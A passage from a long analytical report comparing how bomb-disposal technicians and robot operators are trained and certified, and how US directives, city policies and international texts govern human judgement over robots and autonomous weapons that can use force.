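If the school still allows three days, that is about 2% of the course. Students probably spend more time at the controls, because they can also use robots when they study improvised devices. That is still not much practice, given that volunteers in a simulator were still getting faster after more than an hour of much simpler driving. But the school may be right to give other skills priority, because technicians can practise driving later at their units, while confusing two fuzes could kill them. Nesukh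 reports that the school is preparing students for a war against a well-equipped enemy, in which they will have to rely on "foundational skills if technology fails".

The threats covered in training also change. Army technicians dealt with more than 100,000 IEDs in Iraq and Afghanistan and now increasingly train for drones that carry explosives, according to Task & Purpose's *EOD teams upend training for threats from IEDs on the ground*.

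The Department of the Air Force has recruits sign a letter acknowledging that about 75% of those who begin EOD training never become technicians. For airmen who transfer from other jobs, the figure is about 40%. Before starting, these airmen spend five to ten working days with an operational unit, where they work in a bomb suit, watch a detonation and have an interview. The visit may put off people who would otherwise have dropped out later, but transferring airmen have also had time to get used to military life, which may explain part of the difference.

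### Staying qualified

An Air Force EOD unit, called a flight, must set aside at least 16 hours a week for each person's proficiency training, not counting physical exercise. The main course takes 1,144 hours, assuming eight-hour days, and at that weekly minimum an airman trains for as long again in about 72 weeks at the home base. Part-time members of the Air National Guard get eight hours of training on each drill day. They usually drill two days a month, so they train about a quarter as much as full-time airmen.

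Each full-time technician must also train with live explosives every month, such as demolition charges or tools that fire a cartridge. Flight leaders may waive some other missed training for anyone who has shown they can do the task, but not the monthly demolition.

Someone who takes a job outside a flight and goes more than 180 days without EOD training may no longer act as a team leader or team member. To return, they must rejoin a training programme, have the flight's leaders evaluate them on every core task, and complete any quality checks they missed. Until then, they may work only under a qualified team leader's direct supervision. After four years in a non-EOD post, or three years out of the service, enlisted technicians must normally retake the basic course. The Air Force evidently shares Bainbridge's view that skills fade without practice.

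A team leader normally needs a formal certification and the 7-level, an advanced skill grade. Team members hold the 3- or 5-level. When a unit is very short of people, a commander may approve a 5-level staff sergeant as leader.

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the only Air Force specialty with authority to render explosive devices safe. A mechanic could not use the robot for that work, even if he drove it better than anyone else on the base. This rule fits the argument that the robot is a tool, because the qualification that matters is knowledge of explosives rather than skill with the machine. Organisations that clear mines can be more flexible, as with the excavator drivers in Iraq.

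The Air Force expects some flights to fall behind on these requirements. According to the manual, a flight with only 36% to 73% of its people will complete fewer evaluations and will probably start losing certifications within 180 days. The remaining people also go on more call-outs, so they may be gaining experience while their certificates lapse. The certificates alone would not show whether they were getting better or worse at the job.

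### Police squads and international standards

American police technicians qualify at the FBI's school and work under separate national guidelines. Away from military bases, civil authorities have the main responsibility for IEDs and commercial explosives, while military teams respond to stray munitions. A police technician is therefore more likely to face a device that has no manual. The Air Force encourages National Guard flights to make agreements with local police to train together, which would give each side practice with the devices the other sees more often.

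The United Nations standards for IED disposal rely less on robots than US Army doctrine does. According to Dreibelbis in 2021, the doctrine requires a team to use a robot for the first approach to any IED, and then to continue remotely if it can do so without increasing the risk to other people's lives or to the mission. The UN standards also favour remote work, but they do not require a robot and allow a team to use ropes instead. This is more practical for a clearance organisation with little money, since the US Army put the price of its robots at $40,000 to $150,000 each. Unlike driving a robot, rope work requires skill in attaching a line to a device without disturbing it.

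The two sets of rules also differ on procedure. The UN warns against "templated drills", while the Air Force has its flights write team-leader guides for five kinds of emergency and follow official technical orders. Both approaches can make sense, depending on the bomb. Engineers know the design of a factory-made bomb, so improvising instead of following a tested procedure would usually be a needless risk. For an IED, there may be no tested procedure. The Air Force tells teams without technical data to find other means of identification, such as an X-ray that shows whether the filling is liquid or solid.

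### What the rules check and what they leave to experience

| Skill | What US military rules and courses require | How the services check it | What they leave to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Attempt a positive identification, and assume the worst if it fails | A second person verifies each identification | Devices with no technical data |
| Choosing between robot and hands | Remote methods first, hand entry last | Inspectors watch practical scenarios | When an exception is justified |
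| Noticing that a machine is wrong | No specific rule for a machine's advice | The second person's check may catch the error | Nearly all of it |
| Working after the machine fails | Foundational skills and regular live practice | Evaluations of core tasks | When to give up on the machine |

Even when a second person verifies the identification of a device, a mistake may go unnoticed, because two people who trained at the same school can share a misconception. The team's report names both people, but if the team then blows up the device where it lies, nobody may ever learn whether they were right.

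The default in Army doctrine is to use a robot rather than send a person forward, unless waiting would put others at greater risk. That exception is vague, so team leaders have to judge when it applies. If a robot's battery dies while it is working on a device outside a hospital, for example, the team can replace the battery in twenty minutes or send someone forward now. The leader has to estimate how much danger the delay adds for the patients. No manual could list every such case, so units have to prepare leaders through practice scenarios and by pairing them with people who have made similar decisions.

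Instructors used to have little reason to teach technicians to catch a machine's wrong advice, because the robots seldom gave advice. But ordinary equipment can also mislead an operator. If the video freezes while the camera is pointing at a bag, the picture looks the same as a live view of a motionless bag. The operator can check by turning the camera. An instructor could freeze the picture without warning during an exercise and time how long each student took to notice. For software that reads X-rays, the instructor could mislabel one picture in twenty. The published descriptions of the EOD courses mention no exercise of either kind.

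An inspector could test the last skill by taking the robot away halfway through a scenario. Some students would have planned for this and others would not, but the inspector would not see the difference in an exercise where the robot always worked.

An Air Force commander may remove a technician whose documented record or lack of skill makes "their reliability and judgment" questionable, and a technician can permanently lose the EOD badge for negligence that reveals poor judgement. These rules let the Air Force act after someone has shown bad judgement, but they don't help it measure the judgement of everyone else.

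### The Army's robotics technicians

The US Army has made robotics a specialist job. Its first ten robotics technicians, all warrant officers (the Army's technical specialists), graduated at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 2 October 2026. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that their 19-week course covered AI, writing code, and using ground robots, drones, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (Slayton, 2026) reports that at the end they had to design, print and program a new robotic system in field conditions. They also learned to build machines that navigate with their own sensors when GPS and radio are unavailable.

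Special Forces chose separate robot specialists over training a member of each existing team. Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown said that the work "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for someone on a team, according to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026). Bomb technicians do operate robots in addition to their other work, because whoever moves a robot's arm beside a bomb should know what the arm might set off. A separate specialist could still help them by repairing the robot or by telling the team that the robot's radio will not work behind a concrete wall.

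The new technicians will mainly advise the commanders of brigades and similar formations on how to use robots in training and operations. Chief Warrant Officer Michael Updike, who designed the programme, told Lawrence that there was "a gap in understanding" on this subject from brigade level up. One graduate said that an adviser also has to understand the tactical situation. Such advice could make commanders less likely to give robots tasks they are bad at. Operator training cannot reduce this kind of over-reliance, because the commander chooses the task before any operator touches the controls.

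Sometimes the best advice will be not to use a robot, and it is unclear whether the course prepares people to give that advice. The Army picked candidates partly for their familiarity with technology, and the graduate whom Lawrence interviewed called his classmates passionate. Building a robot in the field tests technicians' ingenuity more than their willingness to advise against using one. Examiners could instead give each technician five missions, two of which soldiers would do better without a robot, and see which ones the technician turned down.

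The Army is expanding the job of robotics technician before anyone can know how well the first ten will do. Slayton reports that the acting Army secretary ordered posts for robotics technicians in "all applicable Army units" on 1 October, the day before the ten graduated. Special Forces' training chief thinks autonomy on the battlefield demands more than drone pilots and mechanics, Tucker (2026) reports in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*.

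Another new course, for robotics and technology integrators, produced its first graduates in May 2026, according to *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026). The U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* describes a three-week pilot course for officers and senior sergeants who will lead units equipped with robots.

An article from the Modern War Institute argues that soldiers' expertise is shifting from flying individual drones to supervising autonomous systems and "validating AI-generated recommendations". The EOD courses seem to cover this skill least. The accounts of the new Army courses describe much building, coding and operating, but no practice in rejecting a bad recommendation.

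### Driving through jamming and lost video

Russian ground-robot operators train to keep driving when the enemy jams their radio, according to Zvezda's *Операторов наземных роботов под Владимиром научили работать в условиях РЭБ* (2026), a report from a training centre near Vladimir, east of Moscow. Zvezda is the Russian defence ministry's television channel, so it has good reason to present the training as a success. The course details are more believable than the praise because they are specific and make practical sense.

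Zvezda reports that trainees begin with the theory of how radio waves spread, bend around obstacles and leave "shadows" behind them. This would help an operator plan a route, because a robot that drives behind a building may lose its signal, and the operator then can't steer it back out. Trainees also learn maintenance, with a routine modelled on that of armoured-vehicle crews. They then drive a course with slopes, water, narrow gaps and rubble while jamming degrades the link and the video. They must keep going even if they lose the video completely.

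While the operator drives, the crew's commander watches the robot through a small drone's camera, guides it through difficult places and warns of approaching attack drones. American bomb technicians and German nuclear responders have used a second robot in much the same way. With this second view, the crew can still drive the robot if its cameras fail, as long as it receives commands. If jamming also cuts the command link, the crew can only watch. Jamming can block the drone's video too, unless the drone uses another frequency or a cable. Fletcher notes that drones on fibre-optic cables are immune to jamming.

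The Russian robots carry ammunition and food forward and bring wounded soldiers back. A robot that stops in the open may be hit within minutes, so a crew that has lost its video has good reason to keep driving. Stopping is usually safer beside a bomb, and Sarah learned to do that when her link dropped. Driving on is one of the most important habits of a crew trained for supply runs, and the crew would have to unlearn it before handling explosives.

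An instructor with the call sign Bury told Zvezda that nobody in the intake had yet received a failing grade. If true, this could mean that the teaching is good, that the course is easy, or that the army needs operators too badly to fail anyone. Many students fail at the American EOD school, but that doesn't prove the teaching is good either. A comparison would require knowing how graduates of both perform in the field, and Zvezda does not report how many robots crews from this course lose.

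### The warning about generative AI

Early in 2026, the US military's main EOD technology centre warned bomb technicians not to upload restricted technical material to generative AI systems, even ones the Pentagon had approved. The warning concerned an online library of instructions for identifying American and foreign weapons and rendering them safe, according to DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data*. Castner, the former Air Force technician, called the library "the bible" and said that in many ways nobody could do the job without it.

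The stated reason for the warning was secrecy. Josh Phillips, a Navy spokesperson, said leaked material could reach adversaries or help people make explosive weapons. Castner pointed out that the library also shows which foreign weapons the United States does not know how to take apart. According to internal correspondence, some users "may be attempting" uploads, but Phillips said there were no known incidents.

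Secrecy does not prevent an AI model from giving wrong answers. Suppose the armed forces ran a model on a closed network from which nothing could leak. If a technician asked about a fuze that exists in two versions, the model could still give a fluent answer that mixed up the steps for both, putting the technician in danger. Equally, a model that never made a mistake could still leak what people had typed into it.

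Gasser's July 2024 editorial, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, cited a test in which language models gave plausible but entirely wrong answers between 3% and 16% of the time. Gasser concluded that generative AI was unsuitable for safety-critical tasks, such as recognising explosive hazards by itself. Those error rates are now out of date, and Gasser expected newer systems to surpass the then-current models before the editorial was published. A general test also could not show how often a model would misstate a bomb-disposal procedure. The EOD technology centre could measure this by asking an approved model several hundred questions whose answers are in the library and having experienced technicians mark the results.

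The acceptable error rate depends on how technicians use the answers. If they acted on them directly, one wrong procedure in a hundred would be far too many. If the model only directed them to a page to read, the same rate might be tolerable, because a wrong page would often be easy to spot. Phillips told DefenseScoop that the EOD community was looking for ways to use AI to bring technical data together for planning and decisions. Requiring technicians to read the original page would fit existing practice, since Air Force teams already have to identify ordnance from official technical data where it exists.

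### Whether training improves judgement

West Point cadets gave in to wrong AI advice less often than civilians did. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that military education might help, but the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. Similarly, a school that loses three-quarters of its recruits could produce graduates with good judgement without improving anyone's, if recruits who already had it were more likely to pass. Suppose, using an invented split, that 30 of every 100 recruits arrive with sound judgement and the school teaches nothing about judgement. If it passes 60% of those 30 and 10% of the other 70, there are 18 graduates from the first group and 7 from the second. The pass rate is then 25%, as in the Air Force's letter, and 72% of the graduates have sound judgement, compared with 30% of those who started.

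That would still be useful, because a bomb squad needs good technicians however it gets them. But if they are good mainly because of how they were selected, a better entrance test would be a cheaper way to get them than a longer course.

Training hours are weak evidence of how well people are prepared, too, because they can be spent on the wrong things. More hours of the Patriot crews' set drills would probably not have prepared them for a false missile track. The Air Force could use its 16 hours a week to practise with unusual devices and failing equipment, or to repeat tasks everyone can already do.

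A fair test would start with qualified technicians, so that selection could not explain the result. The Air Force could randomly choose half of a group of flights to spend two of their weekly hours on ambiguous cases, such as a mislabelled X-ray, a device in no manual or a robot that stops halfway. The other flights would train as usual. Six months later, assessors who did not know which flights had done the extra work would grade everyone on new cases. In some of these, the machine's advice should look doubtful but be right, so that technicians could not score well by always rejecting it. Gasser suggested teaching children to avoid mines by using AI to give them a different scenario each time. The same method would stop technicians from memorising the answers.

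The Air Force could also learn more from records it already keeps. Flights must report on each response within seven working days, and staff officers use the reports to look for deficiencies and plan training. If technicians also recorded their first identification before a colleague checked it, the Air Force could count how often the colleague corrected them and see whether this changed after a training course.

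Technicians who return after more than 180 days away already have to repeat the evaluation of every core task. Comparing their results with those of the technicians they rejoin could show whether skill at driving a robot fades faster than skill at reading an X-ray. Flights could then spend more of their 16 hours on whichever skill fades faster. The comparison would have to allow for differences in seniority, because many returning technicians have been in staff jobs and may be more senior than the people they rejoin.

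## Rules on human judgement when a robot can use force

In July 2016 the Dallas police used an existing type of bomb-disposal robot to set off an explosion that killed a man. Governments have since had to decide when people may use a robot to kill, and armed forces must also consider weapons that select their own targets. Most of their rules leave the decision to people, but are vague about how much time, information and skill those people must have.

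### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers during a rally in downtown Dallas. Police negotiated with him, then sent in a robot carrying a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, and detonated the explosive near him. No US police department had done this before, according to the Daily Herald's *Officials*. *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb* (Silverman, 2016), a request for public records, identified the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1.

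The police chief, David Brown, said soon afterwards that he had made the decision because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the threat to his officers. The robot carried a charge to a particular spot, as it might have carried a disruptor to a suspicious bag, and nobody has suggested that it chose anything. A bomb technician's training helps them place the charge, but it doesn't help them decide whether to kill someone.

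Dallas prosecutors must take all police shootings to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. In January 2018, they announced that the grand jury in this case had declined to charge the officers. But KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that the authorities had withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations. So outsiders couldn't check whether the negotiations had failed, which was half of Brown's reason. The grand jury considered only whether to charge anyone with a crime, not whether the police should have waited longer. A bomb squad can usually wait with little risk once people have moved away, but Johnson was armed and could still have shot someone.

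San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors debated the question before any such emergency. On 29 November 2022, it voted 8 to 3 for an equipment policy that let police use robots to apply potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) quotes Chief William Scott calling this "a last resort option" at a time of growing mass violence.

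A week later, after protests, the board voted unanimously to ban the practice. Gordon Mar, a supervisor who changed sides, had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Dean Preston, who led the opposition, argued in a press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, that the city should look for ways to reduce police use of force instead of adding new tools for killing.

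San Francisco's ban on killer robots was only "for now", because the board sent the matter back to a committee and could still allow lethal use in limited cases, according to Fortune's *San Francisco bans killer robots week after authorizing deadly force* (2022). The ban still appears to be in force, since no news outlet seems to have reported a later vote to lift it.

Opponents in both cities objected to what people would do with the robots, not to autonomy. San Francisco's police had asked for remote-controlled robots, which an officer would have operated throughout, so a rule requiring human control would not have satisfied Preston. A city that shares this concern has to regulate what police may use robots for as well as how the robots are controlled.

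### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. Its central requirement is that designers make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not cover police forces or most of the machines that bomb technicians use. It exempts unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are, as well as mines and unexploded ordnance. It also would not cover a program that labels half-buried shells, although a wrong label could kill a technician.

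It divides weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

| Stage | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
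|---|---|---|
| Design | Controls that trained operators readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear ways to switch functions on and off | How much time and information an operator needs |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and more tests after software changes | The acceptable rate of mistakes, which officials must work out separately |
| Training | Certification that operators can exercise appropriate judgement, and regular reviews of whether they and their commanders understand the system's limits | The hours, the content and the pass mark |
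| Approval | Senior officials' consent before formal development and again before fielding | Whether the public learns of any decision |

One design rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further instructions. A drone whose radio the enemy has jammed cannot get instructions, so it would have to break off if it could not stay within the limits. The rule lets it continue without contact while it stays within them.

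The training rule sensibly covers commanders as well as operators, but the directive doesn't mention automation bias. A service could teach its operators exactly how a weapon works and where it fails, never have them practise rejecting its advice, and still argue that it had complied.

Approval requires two reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the training and controls allow appropriate judgement. If there is an urgent military need, any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews.

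Many weapons are exempt from the strictest scrutiny. The main exemptions are for semi-autonomous weapons and for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as missiles. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on design, testing and training. Exempting missile defence is sensible in that it is familiar and has to be fast, but Patriot killed friendly aircrew in 2003, which makes defensive weapons an odd category to exempt.

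### What "appropriate" leaves undefined

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, no formal or agreed definition exists elsewhere either. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the setting.

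A crew facing a missile ten seconds away cannot deliberate like an officer planning tomorrow's strike, so it is reasonable not to set one amount of human judgement for every weapon. But the department could still require each programme to specify its own, for example by stating the minimum time an operator will have and the evidence the screen will show. Inspectors could then plant errors and test whether operators given that time and evidence catch them.

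Officials have also described the rule as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. People usually take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each attack. The directive doesn't use the phrase or require that approval, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human action. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision, and an article in War on the Rocks complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a requirement "that doesn't even exist".

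It can also be hard to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

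At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone ten kilometres in any direction in those 20 minutes, so the drones would have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres. They might find tanks that were never part of the formation and that the commander who approved the attack had not assessed. The weapon would be classed as semi-autonomous even though it did much of the target selection itself.

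A weapon's category can also depend on how people use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find and track targets by itself. Anduril markets the drone as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive forbids commanders from moving a weapon out of an exempt category without approval. Compliance depends on orders and settings, which an outsider cannot check by looking at the drone.

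### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable AI and for commanders to remain accountable. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public one.

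Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that 90 days was enough. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops. Gallego also warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. An annual review could help reduce this risk if it drew on the previous year's accidents, but if its main purpose was speed, it would give officials a chance each year to drop safeguards.

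Congress may put the standard into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and partly define them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

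The most useful provision may be a central record of failures and near misses. If crews were willing to report them, the record would include mistakes caught before they caused accidents, which are missing from accident reports. Another provision would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding "essential warfighter skills", a phrase quoted by the Arms Control Association.

The bill's future was uncertain in July, and the House committee's version was less detailed. The Senate draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

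The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use far more of these machines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. This will strain the approval process, because an approved weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially, and somebody has to judge what counts as substantial. Making that judgement is manageable for one missile system updated every few years, but much harder for dozens of drone types that get new software every month.

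Companies that supply AI have tried to set their own limits. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The June memorandum then directed national security agencies to make sure that no company could block or disable an AI system that the forces depend on. There is a good case for this, since a crew's equipment should not be switched off in battle. But it also makes a supplier's terms a weak safeguard, so the limits will have to come from the government's own rules.

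### International texts

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. Its training clause is better than the directive's in one respect, because it calls for training everyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to understand what the system can and cannot do, so that they can make judgements that suit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

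The clause includes people who approve the use of AI, so it covers the officer who signs off a list of targets as well as the person at the console. It also names automation bias, but it treats understanding a system as the way to avoid that bias, which the experiments support only in part. The volunteers in the smoke-filled building had seen their robot get lost and followed it anyway. The clause doesn't mention algorithm aversion, so a course could satisfy it by teaching people to distrust everything.

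States have discussed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace set the goal of a legal ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reports that states had not met that goal by July 2026, partly because they disagree about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon.

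A draft that government experts discussed in 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two main camps' preferred terms. States could sign such a text without agreeing on what an operator must be able to do. They would then have the same argument again when they first applied the text to a real weapon.

### Judgement or control

The United States has argued for "judgement" in these talks. Its best reason is that a person can make a sound decision about force without controlling each shot. An officer can study an area, confirm that no friendly aircraft will enter it, and switch on a missile defence for ten minutes. That may be more careful than having a frightened operator approve each interceptor. Kahn makes a similar point about control with the example of a catapult launch, during which pilots keep their hands off the stick.

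The officer's decision may come too early to be useful, because the judgement behind it is sound only while the area stays the same. A diverted airliner could enter the area minutes later. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the American standard as requiring that people can still understand, intervene in and override the system. This interpretation would resolve much of the disagreement, but the directive does not clearly support it. The directive calls for the ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways, but its definition of autonomous weapons also includes ones whose operator cannot override them after launch.

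Campaigners and many other states want "meaningful human control" because they fear that "judgement" could cover almost any weapon, as long as somebody made a decision at some point. Control is supposed to mean that a person understands a particular attack and can still prevent it. Human Rights Watch (2023), with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, wants national laws and a treaty that prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It also points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. A treaty would bind the whole state, and the Pentagon could not rewrite it as it can its own directive.

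However, "control" is no more precise than "judgement", and a person's control can be merely formal. If the allegations about Lavender are true, officers formally controlled every strike because they approved each target, but their 20-second checks could hardly have caught an error. A treaty that required a human to approve each attack, but set no requirements for evidence or review time, would permit the same practice.

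A former soldier's account shows why people feel strongly that a human should make the decision, and why that is not enough. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He told the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

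Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them, because it computes and does not judge. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and a soldier infers which from the context. The story is good evidence that a person can take responsibility in a way that a machine cannot. But it is no evidence that people make fewer mistakes than machines, because it is about an experienced person with full control who got it wrong, and Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped.

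Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in orderly airspace, where there is less clutter. That is reasonable compared with a city street, but Patriot's mistakes happened in the sky, where friendly aircraft were following planned routes. An uncluttered background makes an object easier to detect, but a radar track can still leave it unclear who is flying the aircraft.

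The third position is that close human control will soon be impractical. Missiles can arrive faster than a person can assess them, and an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without radio contact. An army that had to keep a person in contact with every weapon would lose its drones wherever jamming was effective. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records a related argument that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

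The case for letting a robot use force without a human decision is strongest for missile defence, where a delay of seconds can be fatal, and weaker for attack, because the attacker usually chooses the time. Jamming doesn't always prevent a human from choosing the target. According to Just Security, when Ukraine struck Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue the attack if they then lost the signal. Militaries also create some of the time pressure themselves, when a headquarters uses software to find targets faster than its staff can check them.

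Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. It looked for one kind of signal that civilians rarely send out, so its users could predict fairly well what it would hit. A drone that looks for "armed men" is much less predictable. Limits on the kind of target, the area and the time can therefore preserve some human judgement when nobody can supervise the attack, but only if the people who set those limits know how the weapon behaves within them.

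All three positions focus on the moment a weapon fires, but software may have shaped the decision long before then. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that runs the whole sequence, from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system. This would close a gap in the present rule, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, even if a separate program found that target, ranked it first and hid the alternatives, as in Talbert's triage trap.

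### Rules and practice

A written rule is evidence of what an organisation has promised and whom it has made responsible, and investigators can compare events with it. If a service fielded an autonomous weapon without certifying its operators, it would clearly breach the directive. As far as the published accounts show, Dallas had no comparable public standard for judging the robot's use.

But the existence of a rule doesn't show that anyone follows it. In 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* described the Pentagon's reluctance to discuss its reviews. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still found the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The directive allows offensive fully autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them, and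 the public has no list of approvals. Its text therefore doesn't support Just Security's inference that the military does not currently authorise such weapons.

Even the number of reviews would be hard to interpret by itself. If the Pentagon announced that it had held none, it might have had no weapons that needed one, fitted them all into the exemptions, or waived the requirement. To make clear which, it would also have to publish the numbers of exemptions and waivers. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that experts welcomed the revised directive's flow chart and working group because they turned a vague process into one that officials could complete. An easier process could lead to more careful reviews or just to more approvals, and outsiders would need to see the results to tell which had happened.

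The records in the Senate draft would cover what the machine did. To find out whether operators exercised judgement, the services would also need to record what they saw, how long they looked, and how often they refused a recommendation, much as Aegis taped the Vincennes crew's button presses. A refusal rate near zero would not prove that operators were deferring to the machine, since its recommendations might be good. Inspectors would still have to test operators with deliberately wrong recommendations.
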